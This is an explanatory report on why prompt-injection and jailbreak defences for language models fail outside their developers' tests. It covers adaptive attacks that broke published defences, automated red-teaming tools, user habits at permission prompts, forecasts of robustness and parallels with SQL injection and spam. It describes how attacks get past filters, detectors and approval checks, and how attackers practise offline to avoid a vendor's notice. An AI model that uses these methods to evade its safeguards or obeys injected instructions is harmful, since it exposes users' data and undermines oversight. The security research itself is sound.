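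He and colleagues favour repetition as the explanation. An attack tool is rewarded for each success, which encourages it to reuse any trick that works. Both tools have a mechanism for encouraging variety, but it responds to differences in wording. The RL-Hammer paper had already reported that the tool satisfied this mechanism by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. When He and colleagues sorted the attacks by technique, they found that, from an early point in both collections, further attacks added little that was relevant to a set of unfamiliar attacks, so the thousands of training examples may have been a few techniques in different words.

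The larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups tested, but the difference was large in only one. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), an account for Help Net Security, converts the main result to 19 hijacked tasks out of 40 with the larger collection and 11 with the smaller. By the same conversion, the other two set-ups that fit the pattern differed by one task and two tasks, and the exception went the other way by one. The experiment therefore shows that collecting more attacks doesn't reliably help, but it is much weaker evidence that collecting more does harm.

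The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, gives the attack tool an extra reward for using a technique it hasn't used before. Attacks on models trained this way succeeded on 0 to 10 per cent of the same 40 tasks, even with about 250 tries at each. That is a much harder test than most defences in this field have faced, and simple attacks had already beaten an undefended model on all 40 tasks. But PIPETTE's developers ran the test themselves, and 12 older defences also did well in their own developers' tests. Google's testing of Gemini 4 also rewards new manipulation techniques, according to *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, though Google hasn't published figures on how many kinds it has covered.

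### The same failure with pictures

Defences for image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture, had already failed in this way. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that a person hardly notices, but enough that the classifier mislabels it. From about 2013, researchers proposed many defences against these, and other researchers broke them several at a time.

The first large batch of failures came in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), in which Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting altered pictures and evaded all ten. One method caught 98.5 per cent of altered handwritten digits when the attack targeted only the image classifier. When they targeted the detector as well, the attack succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10 per cent larger.

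*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Attacks on image classifiers usually calculate which small change to the picture will most increase the error, make that change and repeat. Seven of the defences disrupted this calculation without removing the errors that the attacks exploit. The team found other ways to do the calculation and broke six completely and one partly. The other two, which trained the classifier on altered pictures, held up, but even the better one labelled only 47 per cent of attacked pictures correctly.

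The 2020 results are the most discouraging, because by then developers were testing nearly all defences against adaptive attacks, as advised, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked 13 recent defences and got past all of them using only well-known techniques.

That makes 30 out of 32 over three years. The researchers chose what to attack, so this isn't a random sample, and the 2018 study excluded defences that came with a mathematical proof. The attackers also had full access to the classifiers. But the developers had claimed their defences would withstand attackers with that access, so they had misjudged their own work.

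The cycle continued after 2020. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reported that another promising image defence had very little resistance to attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the field and credits two approaches with surviving adaptive tests. The first, training on altered pictures, still works, but it lowers accuracy on normal pictures and becomes impractical for large models. The second, defences with proofs, guarantees only that very small alterations will fail, often ones too small for a person to see.

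### Why the advice didn't end the practice

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) told researchers that testing a defence only against attacks not designed for it was "of very limited utility". Six years later, most language model defences were still being tested this way, and Nasr and colleagues judged that testing was in a worse state than it had been for image models a decade earlier.

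One reason is that adaptive tests are easy to do badly. Many of the developers whose defences were broken in 2020 had tested them with an attack that broke someone else's defence, without rethinking it. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that earlier papers were partly responsible because they presented the attack that worked but not how its inventors had found it, so readers could copy the attack but couldn't learn how to invent a new one.

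A developer who tries hard to break a system and fails will report zero successful attacks whether the system is strong or the developer missed something. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the defender has to show that none does. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) compares this to writing a proof, which is easy to get wrong, and adds that readers can rarely spot a flawed test from the paper alone. It proposes a check in which the tester plants errors in the classifier and sees whether the attack finds them. If the attack misses these, its failure to find others doesn't show that there are none.

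Testing a defence properly became even harder with language models, and *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why. With images, researchers had agreed on how much an attacker could change, success meant a wrong label, and a standard algorithm searched for the worst case faster than any person could. With language, an attacker can write anything. Whether an answer counts as harmful is a matter of judgement, often left to another model that attackers can also fool. Small changes in wording have unpredictable effects, so automatic search works poorly and the best attackers are often people, who cost money and can't repeat an experiment exactly. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a result may not hold a month later. A fixed list of attacks avoids these difficulties, and two teams that use the same list can at least compare scores.

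Defences can pass their designers' tests and fail against outsiders even when the designers are careful and honest, although vendors also have commercial reasons to prefer easy tests. Designers normally change a defence when they think of an attack that breaks it. The attacks that remain are the ones they didn't think of, so they are poorly placed to find them in a test. Nasr and colleagues still recommend that designers try to break their own defences, since they know the system best, but also that they make it as easy as possible for outsiders to try.

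### What a success rate means to someone who tries again

A low success rate can also mislead people when the test was sound, because attackers rarely stop after one attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The 63 per cent chance of fooling Dana's assistant is 1 − 0.99^100, for 100 attempts with a 1 per cent success rate each.

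| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Reading the table diagonally shows that after a tenfold improvement, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That helps the defender a great deal if each attempt takes a week of expert work, but hardly at all if it costs a fraction of a cent.

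The assumption that attempts are independent is often wrong, and the formula can then underestimate or overestimate an attacker's chances. An attacker who learns from failures will do better than it predicts. But if attacks always work in 1 per cent of scenarios and never in the rest, a hundred attempts at one of the rest will achieve nothing. The retest of 12 defences suggests that scenarios do differ in difficulty. Against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, the search succeeded in 47 per cent of scenarios within 800 tries, and the median success came at about the 74th. If every scenario had been equally hard and every try equally likely to succeed, the median success would have come at around the 340th. The search succeeded early in some scenarios and not at all in others, and an average success rate doesn't show which kind a given user is in.

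A result of zero successes needs the same care. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper confidence bound, which is about 3/n. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts on Claude Code in auto mode and none worked, so the bound was about 0.4 per cent, provided that all 720 were independent.

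The 720 runs probably weren't independent, because Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, and a scenario that fails once is more likely to fail on its other runs. If the repeats add no information at all, the effective sample size is 72 and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.4 per cent to about 4 per cent. The right bound lies somewhere in between. An attacker with 100 fresh attacks of the same kind would have about a one in three chance of getting through at a rate of 0.4 per cent, and would almost certainly succeed at 4 per cent. Both figures are upper bounds, so the real rate may be far lower.

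Both bounds also apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. The calculation treats the 72 scenarios as a random sample of all the attacks Claude Code will face, but no one can sample attacks that haven't been invented yet. Rehberger's attack was of a kind the test didn't include, so it contradicts neither bound.

### Is 99 per cent a failing grade?

People in security say that stopping 99 per cent of attacks is a failing grade, and Willison made a version of this objection to detectors in 2022. Defences often stop far fewer attacks than their own tests suggest. MetaSecAlign blocked 98 per cent of attacks in its own test and 4 per cent in the adaptive one, so the first figure reflected the test more than the defence.

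The saying holds when attackers lose little by failing and a single success does the victim great harm. Anyone can send Dana a hundred emails, and only one has to work for the sender to get her bank statements. The saying also holds when a successful attack can be copied, as a universal jailbreak can. In that case, whether anybody will find a way through matters far more than how the average attempt does.

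A defence that only lowers the success rate of attacks still helps against an attacker who sends the same email to 10,000 people and takes whatever comes back. Cutting the rate from 30 per cent to 1 per cent reduces the number of victims from 3,000 to 100. That spares 2,900 people, even if a determined attacker could have reached them by other means. This is also the strongest argument for detectors, which Nasr and colleagues recommend as one limited layer of defence because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

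A lower attack success rate protects the vendor even more when failed attempts have consequences. Suppose every failed attempt carries a 10 per cent risk that the vendor notices and permanently bans the attacker. An attacker with a 1 per cent success rate then gets through about 9 per cent of the time, however patient they are, because they are usually caught first. If the success rate is 0.1 per cent, they get through about 1 per cent of the time. Without the risk of a ban, a patient attacker would eventually get through at either rate. Anthropic's plan to detect people working on a jailbreak of Fable 5 relied on something like this, but the approach works only while attackers have to practise on the vendor's own system. Someone who can download a similar model, or buy the same detector, can fail ten thousand times without the vendor noticing and send only the attempt that works.

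## What do surveys, interviews and forecasts show about practitioners' beliefs?

Researchers who publish a near-zero attack success rate for their own defence show how confident they are in it. Most people who build or run language model systems publish no such results, so the only ways to learn what they believe are to ask them, watch what they do, or get them to make predictions.

Studies from 2026 provide reasonable evidence about what practitioners know and do, but hardly any about how far they trust their defences. To see why this gap matters, suppose three companies sell email assistants with the same weakness. The first company's developers have never heard of prompt injection. The second company's developers think their filter stops it. The third company's developers know their filter is weak, but release the assistant anyway because a competitor has just released one. The three products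 look the same from the outside, but only the developers who trust their filter have misjudged how hard the problem is.

### Knowledge of the attacks

The most detailed evidence about what practitioners know comes from China. For *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 independent developers, who build AI agents alone or in small groups and release them directly to the public. Most had answered a notice on the social media platforms Rednote and WeChat. The interviews lasted 40 minutes on average, and each developer received about $50. One developer had a background in security or privacy.

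One developer raised prompt injection on their own, and compared it to older attacks on databases. Eight recognised that someone might write a message to extract an agent's private information or otherwise misuse the agent. One had seen this happen, when a viewer's comment made a digital presenter start meowing like a cat. Eleven didn't know about attacks such as reverse-engineering a model, even when the interviewer asked about them directly. The developers worried more about wrong answers, copyright and content unsafe for children, which Zhang and colleagues count as limitations of the model, not security risks.

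The paper's conclusion that these developers are "blind to security vulnerabilities like prompt injection" is stronger than its counts support. Sixteen of the 28 mentioned at least some of the risks in a published security framework that includes prompt injection, and one had learned how to counter prompt injection in training at a company. The developer with the meowing presenter clearly understood that a stranger's text could take over an agent, whatever they called it.

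Whether the interviewer names a risk first also matters. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks (2026)*, a study of people who defend organisations' computer systems, the interviewers first let participants list the challenges themselves. They then presented five risks specific to language models, because they thought security experts without machine-learning expertise might not think of them. If security specialists may need such prompting, it is not very surprising that only one of 28 independent developers mentioned prompt injection without being asked about it.

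The sample is also small. Even if the 28 developers had been chosen at random, a result of one in 28 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from almost zero to 18 per cent. They were volunteers, and Zhang and colleagues warn that volunteers may be more engaged than other independent developers. If so, general awareness is even lower. The results may not apply to other countries, or to large companies with security teams.

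The interviews also suggest why vendors' warnings don't reach everybody. Twenty-one of the 28 interviewees rarely read formal documents, such as privacy policies, before building a company's service into their product. They learned about risks from social media, friends, AI chatbots and their own users. Users will complain about a wrong answer but may never notice that an injection has sent their data to a stranger.

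Similar gaps existed before language models became popular. Zhang and colleagues review earlier studies of people who built other machine-learning systems. They report that Kumar and others (2020) found practitioners unequipped to handle attacks on their models, and that Bieringer and others (2022) found practitioners confused such attacks with ordinary security threats. In their summary of Mink and others (2023), developers lacked teaching materials and encouragement from employers, and left the matter to "those security guys".

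But later in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues cite these studies as evidence that machine-learning practitioners had "broad threat awareness", unlike the developers they interviewed. Both descriptions of the practitioners could be true if they could name the attacks but not stop them. Still, the two descriptions make it hard to tell whether today's independent developers know less than their predecessors did.

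### Confidence in defences

None of these studies asked practitioners how hard they think it is to fix prompt injection or jailbreaks, or how often they expect their own defences to fail. So they don't directly measure how far practitioners underestimate the problem, and the interviews give only indirect signs.

Six of the developers in China did not add protections on their own servers because they assumed reputable services were secure by default. Ten placed at least some of the responsibility on others, such as the platform or the user. One said companies like OpenAI had more responsibility "because their companies are bigger".

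The developers' trust in OpenAI isn't good evidence that they thought it had fixed prompt injection. They were mostly talking about stored data and privacy, and a large cloud company may well protect a database better than one person working alone. Trusting a large provider to prevent prompt injection would still be a mistake, since OpenAI itself calls the problem unsolved.

Nine developers said they were leaving security and privacy until the product had grown or somebody had threatened it. This may be a sound judgement about risk, because few attackers will bother with an app that has fifty users. They are underestimating the difficulty only if they also assume that they can easily add protection later. Securing an agent that already reads strangers' messages and handles private files may require redesigning it, but the paper doesn't report what the developers expected the later work to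 involve.

Ten developers had restricted their agents to fixed workflows, mainly because language models make things up and behave unpredictably. A fixed workflow also limits what an attacker can make an agent do, so a developer who has never heard of prompt injection can build a safer product than one who understands it well but relies on a filter.

Programmers who use coding agents don't sound especially confident in them either. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 to check the findings. Half of the interviewees worked in Sweden, and just over half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. Participants felt they understood what they could see, such as changes to files, but were less sure how an agent made decisions or used data. They were fairly comfortable giving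 agents limited, low-risk access, but more reluctant to let them handle sensitive data or take destructive actions.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents what would make them willing to give an agent more freedom. Most wanted the agent to do its work reliably. In more than half of the answers, users also asked for firm limits on the agent, or for actions that people can observe or undo. People who expected better training to make agents secure would have less reason to ask for these things. But the respondents may have been thinking about an agent's own mistakes, which call for the same precautions as an attack.

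There is better evidence of overconfidence in a related area, programming with AI assistants. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The experimenters measured both the code's security and people's beliefs about it, so they could compare the two. In a similar study of language model systems, researchers would ask developers to predict how many attacks would get past their defences, then run the attacks. The results would show whether developers were too confident or too pessimistic.

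### Behaviour at the permission prompt

Many programmers who check an agent's code carefully pay less attention to its actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Actions such as deleting data or reading a file of passwords can do damage that a review of the finished code wouldn't reveal.

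Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved agents' actions without close review more often than developers who knew of none. People who use agents all day probably hear about more incidents and also face more requests for approval, so this doesn't mean that hearing about an incident makes people careless. The finding is still evidence against the idea that practitioners will protect themselves once they are told about the danger.

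Online polls on this subject deserve little trust unless their organisers explain how they cleaned the data. This survey's team recruited people mainly through LinkedIn and the paid research platform Prolific, and offered $6 for a valid response. It kept 203 of 583 submissions. It rejected 251 because the respondents had finished too quickly, and five because the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model. One rejected submission contained an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". The remaining respondents were not a representative sample of programmers, and they described their own habits, which people often do inaccurately.

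According to Anthropic's usage records, Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of the permission requests they see, but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for a whole task. Anthropic suggested that many users were approving commands by reflex. It published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with auto mode, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly.

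The 97 per cent approval rate alone does not show this, because it would be the right rate if 97 of every 100 commands were harmless and users rejected the other three. Anthropic says that most of the commands are probably safe and routine. The comparison with plans doesn't show it either, because users have more reasons to reject a plan than a command. For example, they can reject a safe plan because it would build the wrong thing.

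To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a special environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. This is a better test because the researchers knew the right answer. Testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. They caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

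This is strong evidence that testers often failed to act as a safeguard, but much weaker evidence about what they believed. A tester could have clicked without thinking that Claude was secure against attack. They might not have read the command, or might have read it without understanding it. They might also have understood it and assumed that nothing bad would happen in an environment built for a study.

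The decline during a session suggests inattention, since people are unlikely to change their minds about prompt injection in an afternoon but do get tired of answering the same question. This evidence isn't conclusive. Somebody who has seen 50 harmless requests has some reason to expect another, and testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50. The testers' own files also weren't at risk, so programmers at work may be more careful.

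The result matters more for the beliefs of people who design agents. A designer who relies on users to approve each command assumes that they will check it. If users miss most of the dangerous commands, that designer has overestimated the safeguard, even if no user has an opinion about security. Anthropic had recognised this problem by March 2026.

In an experiment by Yan, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved actions one by one, some relied on a model to review them, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The rules blocked fewer cases of the agent exceeding its authority than either of the other methods, and participants explicitly approved most of those actions when they came up.

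Standing permissions are somewhat better evidence of belief than single clicks, because people choose them deliberately. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command.

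But users can have good reasons to turn off permission prompts. Someone who runs Claude Code in a sandbox with no private data risks little by doing so. Someone else may think the prompts are useless without thinking the agent is safe. Records of millions of Claude Code sessions, which Wu and colleagues also cite, show that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them have evidently switched from checking each step to watching the work as a whole. That may catch a mistake in time, but it won't stop an attack that takes only a second.

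Salerno and colleagues therefore advise companies not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. A user who approves an action forty times may want the agent to have that power, or may be approving it only to get back to work.

### Forecasts of robustness

A forecast with a date and a number shows what somebody expected more clearly than an interview does, and other people can check it. In August 2021, machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group set up a contest to predict AI progress on four benchmarks over the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people took part through the forecasting platform Hypermind, and each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool.

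One benchmark measured how often an image classifier correctly labels small pictures that an attacker has altered. The others measured how well models solve mathematics problems, answer exam questions and recognise actions in video. The first forecasts came due on 30 June 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best result by then |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
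| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Attacked pictures labelled correctly (CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Resistance to attack was the only area in which progress fell short of the forecast. The error was small, and the forecasters had given a result like this a reasonable chance. They did much worse on mathematics and exam questions, where the results fell outside their 90 per cent confidence ranges. The contest therefore suggests that they only slightly underestimated the difficulty of making classifiers robust, in the same year that they seriously underestimated how quickly AI would become more capable.

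More capable language models haven't been much more secure. In results Davies presented in 2025, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks.

The contest is limited evidence about practitioners because most of the forecasters did not build the systems. They were also predicting a score on an image task, and a single year's result can't show a consistent bias.

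### Forecasts about jailbreaks and prompt injection

In mid-2024 a researcher known as Davidad, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, made a much bolder forecast. He wrote on Twitter that he expected jailbreaks of language models to be a solved problem by the end of the year. He said he was willing to say so in public because of a new paper that introduced Circuit Breakers, a method that trains a model to disrupt its own processing when it begins to produce something harmful.

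John David Pressman, who follows AI research, opened a market called *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle (2024)* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Jailbreaks would count as solved if it was reasonably certain that a company could offer the public a model with dangerous abilities without users being able to bring those abilities out. For the market to resolve as yes, three well-regarded experts had to state before the end of 2024 that this had happened. A solution could count even if companies hadn't yet adopted it.

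Some of the optimism in the discussion was based on a public jailbreaking competition as well as a static test. About 500 people had registered for the competition, which was still under way, and no one had yet broken three models that used Circuit Breakers and related techniques. One commenter wrote that "Making LLMs robust is looking much easier than for discriminative vision models", meaning image classifiers. Another pointed out that models of this family also refused harmless requests, such as a request for instructions on growing roses. Pressman agreed that a model's resistance counted only if the model remained useful.

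Before the market closed, its 95 traders put the chance that experts would announce a solution at 4 per cent. An announcement isn't quite the same as a solution, but later tests leave little doubt that no solution existed. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences in 2025, including Circuit Breakers, and Davies's team was still jailbreaking every model it tested.

Davidad's forecast was wrong, and it is one of the clearest examples of someone with relevant expertise underestimating the difficulty. He also gave a date, which OpenAI had not done in 2023. But one person's mistake is weak evidence of what his colleagues thought, and the traders' low price shows that many people who followed the subject disagreed with him, at least by the end.

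Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who worked on many of the tests that broke earlier defences, has tried to get more people to commit to specific forecasts about AI. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) complained that many people had very confident opinions about AI but would have been just as confident, and completely wrong, five years earlier. He published about 30 questions, half asking for the probability of an event and half for a range that the respondent was 90 per cent sure would contain the answer. He offered to remind people of their answers every January from 2026 to 2030.

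One of his questions asks when a leading open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, will reliably withstand jailbreaks and prompt injection. He gives Linux and the Chrome browser as examples of software that is reliable enough without being perfect. Yet he also requires that no research paper has shown how to break the model. Researchers publish attacks on Chrome, so two people who agree about the future of AI security could give different answers, depending on which criterion they apply.

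Manifold traders also bet on this question in *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, giving a 22 per cent chance that such a model would exist by 1 January 2026, 51 per cent a year later and 83 per cent by 2030. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25.

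A month before the first date, Davies reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The date passed without such a model, so the traders' 22 per cent forecast scores about 0.05, which is respectable. If no such model appears before 1 January 2027, their 51 per cent forecast for that date will score about 0.26, slightly worse than a forecast of 50 per cent. But only seven people had traded, with very little play money, so a single enthusiast could have set these prices, and they are very weak evidence of what practitioners in general expect.

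Specialists in machine-learning security seem to have been more cautious. For *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, Matthew Jagielski asked 22 of them, mostly people he had met at a research conference, to name the worst outcome they expected from prompt injection in 2025. They included Eric Wallace, who had led OpenAI's work on the instruction hierarchy, and Carlini and several other researchers who later took part in the retest of 12 defences. About half expected an injection to make a coding agent write malicious code, and about half expected one to steal private data, though some gave more than one answer.

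Jagielski remembered only one person who mentioned defences. He took this as a sign that the others didn't expect a complete solution that year, and none arrived. However, he pointed out that the question may have produced this result. The worst attack of the year will probably hit a poorly defended system, so someone could expect an excellent defence to appear and still give the same answer. The poll was also informal, and its participants knew far more about these attacks than most people who build products.

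Five participants thought prompt injection wouldn't do much damage in 2025. One of them, Yiming Zhang, guessed that losses would stay below $10 million because people wouldn't yet trust agents with enough access. Javier Rando expected criminals to find other attacks easier and more profitable. Neither predicted that anyone would solve prompt injection. An attack can be hard to prevent and still cause little harm for a while if few attackers have reason to use it.

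## Were earlier vulnerability classes also dismissed as easy to fix?

SQL injection, the older attack that people most often compare with prompt injection, did most of its damage years after its discovery. A hacker publicly described it in December 1998. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says the attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had protected them.

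People could make two mistakes in those twelve years. They could misjudge the engineering and deny that the flaw mattered. They could also know the remedy and assume that everybody would apply it, a misjudgment of other people that even someone who understood the engineering could make.

### SQL injection

Programs use a language called SQL to give commands to most databases. Suppose the garden centre has a web page where customers type a surname to see their orders. A carelessly written program pastes whatever the customer types into an SQL command and has the database run the result. If a visitor types a piece of SQL instead of a surname, the database may run that too, and reveal or delete other customers' records.

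rain.forest.puppy (1998), in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, described the attack in the hackers' magazine Phrack. The author, whose real name is Jeff Forristal, wrote that a colleague had reported the problem to Microsoft, whose database they had tested. In his paraphrase, Microsoft answered that it was "not a problem" and that nobody needed to do anything to stop it. He found this hilarious.

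This is a clear case of denial if the paraphrase is fair, but it comes from somebody who was making fun of the company. Microsoft may have meant only that its database accepted several commands at once by design, and that the hole was in websites that passed on strangers' text unchecked. Microsoft's *Security Advisory*, a later warning about automated attacks on such sites, treated the threat as serious and offered tools for finding the hole, but it still blamed web pages that "do not follow security best practices". Anthropic similarly told Rehberger in 2026 that auto mode was "working as designed". A vendor can be right about that while its customers are still exposed.

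The 1998 article also contained the remedy. It listed several precautions and then recommended, "best of all", that programmers pass a visitor's input to the database as parameters.

A query with parameters works in two steps. The program first sends the database a command with a gap in it, such as a request for all orders under the surname *blank*. The database determines what that command does before it fills the gap with what the visitor typed, so it treats that text as a name to look up, whatever it contains. If a visitor types SQL, the database searches for a customer with that text as a surname. The programmer therefore doesn't need to know what attacks look like.

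Many websites relied on a weaker defense called magic quotes, a feature of PHP, a programming language behind much of the early web. According to PHP's *What are Magic Quotes*, the feature was on by default and put a backslash before any quotation mark a visitor typed, so that the database would read the mark as part of the text and not as the end of it. The PHP manual says the feature was meant "to help prevent SQL Injection" and that it helped a few beginners write safer code "blissfully and unknowingly".

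Forristal had already found a gap in this sort of protection. One type of Microsoft web page altered quotation marks automatically, which protected text but not numbers, because numbers in SQL are written without quotation marks. Magic quotes had the same limitation.

By April 2008 PHP's developers wanted to remove magic quotes. PHP's *Request for Comments*, a proposal from that month, recorded general agreement that the feature was "not the best solution to any problem". But Convissor (2011), in a later proposal also titled *Request for Comments*, pointed out that some people were relying on magic quotes without knowing it, so switching it off without a warning would open holes in their websites. He wanted to phase it out over several major versions, but the developers removed it in the next one, PHP 5.4, released in March 2012.

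The developers of PHP acknowledged the flaw by building in a defence against it. But the defence was incomplete, and because it worked silently, beginners had no reason to learn the complete one, which had been available for years. MySQL, a popular free database, introduced prepared statements, a form of the parameter method, in 2004.

That date comes from an alert that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued twenty years later. CISA (2024) announced the alert on 25 March 2024 in response to a 2023 attack in which the criminal group Cl0p used SQL injection to steal data through a file-transfer product made by Progress. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) reports that the security company Emsisoft counted 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people as victims.

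CISA and FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) stated that the industry had known how to eliminate SQL injection flaws "at scale for decades". Others had called these flaws "unforgivable" since at least 2007, yet in 2023 they still appeared on lists of the most dangerous and most stubborn software weaknesses. The agencies asked manufacturers to conduct formal code reviews and to give programmers tools that use parameterized queries by default. They also warned against relying on sanitizing input, which they called brittle.

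David C, however, writes that SQL injection is "now rarely seen in websites". Both accounts can be right, because the American alert concerns commercial software products, and a flaw in one product that thousands of organisations use can do more harm than flaws in many small websites.

So the remedy was known from the start, but 25 years later some companies still hadn't applied it. This is weaker evidence of misjudgement than it seems, because it doesn't show that anyone expected those companies to apply it. Litchfield's *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages*, an early paper on the attack, blamed developers' "lack of understanding, or even a complete ignorance" of the problem. In *Secure by Design Alert* (2024), from the security training organisation SANS, an editor commenting on the alert called SQL injection the "least necessary" vulnerability and blamed companies' preference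 for shipping fast. Developers who have never heard of a flaw, or who know about it but are in a hurry, haven't predicted how easy it will be to fix.

### Buffer overflows

A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for input. If the program doesn't check the input's length, a long input can overwrite whatever is stored next to the buffer. That data sometimes determines what the computer runs next, so an attacker who carefully chooses the part that overflows can take control of the program.

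Security planners working for the US Air Force described buffer overflows in 1972. They took the problem seriously and proposed six years of research into making shared computers secure. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program written by a graduate student, broke into several thousand computers, partly by using a buffer overflow. By then, people who read the security literature had known about the flaw for 16 years.

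Engineers have since developed partial defences, and CISA and FBI's *Eliminating Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities* (2025) recommends several. One is the canary, a known value that the program stores beside a buffer and checks later. If the value has changed, something has overflowed, and the program can stop before the overflow does any damage. Testing tools can find "many (but not all)" overflow errors before release.

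Memory-safe languages go further by managing memory for the programmer and blocking any write outside a buffer, whatever the input. That removes the whole class of flaw from code written in them, but the agencies note that programmers can switch the protection off and that safe code doesn't repair older, unsafe code it works with. Rewriting existing software also takes "significant effort", so the agencies suggest using the safer languages for new code first and then moving the most exposed older code.

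This is quite different from SQL injection, which a programmer can usually fix with a few extra lines. Google's Android team began writing new code in memory-safe languages in 2019, after it calculated that dealing with memory flaws would cost more in the long run than preventing them. Other companies may have reached a different answer or put off the calculation. The alert nevertheless calls buffer overflows "unforgivable" too. Its examples are flaws catalogued between 2022 and 2025, half a century after the Air Force's planners described the problem.

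None of this shows that people dismissed buffer overflows as easy to fix. If they misjudged the problem, they probably expected good tools and habits to spread faster than they did. But the history would look much the same if everyone had correctly foreseen that replacing decades of old code would be slow.

### Cross-site scripting

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets hostile code into a page on a trusted website, for instance through a comment box, and other visitors' browsers run it as if the site's owner had written it. Microsoft engineers named the attack early in 2000. A thorough fix requires each site to ensure that browsers display visitors' text and never run it.

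Browser makers tried to protect people from sites that hadn't done this. Microsoft built a filter into Internet Explorer 8 in 2009, and Google added one to Chrome the next year. Both filters looked for suspicious code that appeared in the browser's request to a site and again in the page that came back, so they couldn't catch code that an attacker had already stored on the site. Researchers also kept finding ways around the filters, and in some cases tricked a filter into disabling or altering parts of a harmless page, which created a new vulnerability. Microsoft dropped its filter from the Edge browser in 2018, and Google removed Chrome's in 2019.

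Microsoft and Google had excellent information about how their cross-site scripting filters performed, and both decided that a partial defence was more trouble than it was worth. Their decision is a useful precedent for detectors of prompt injection. It doesn't show that either company had expected too much, because the filters had a narrow purpose and weren't meant to end cross-site scripting.

Browser makers could remove their filters because websites had better ways to protect themselves by then. A company that removes its prompt injection detector can only fall back on limiting what the agent can do. The removal of the browser filters is therefore a better argument against relying on a detector than against having one.

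### Spam

Unwanted bulk email goes back to 1978, when a computer salesman sent an advertisement to several hundred people on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Spam isn't a software flaw, since a mail program that delivers it is working correctly, but it led to a famous promise of a quick fix. Like a defense against prompt injection, and unlike one against SQL injection, a spam filter has to classify ordinary language written by someone who wants to get past it.

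In January 2004 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." CBS News' *Gates*, a report from the time, describes three methods he had in mind. The sender might have to solve a puzzle that only a person could solve, or the sender's computer might have to do a calculation that was trivial for a few messages but impractical for millions. The third method, which Gates expected to win in the long run, was to let recipients charge strangers for unwanted email.

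Microsoft softened the forecast almost immediately. Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam* quotes a company spokesman as saying that spam would be down to "a very manageable level" and would be "almost an afterthought". He was predicting that spam would succeed less often, which is a weaker claim than "solved" suggests. At the time, spam made up about 60 per cent of email, according to the filtering company Brightmail.

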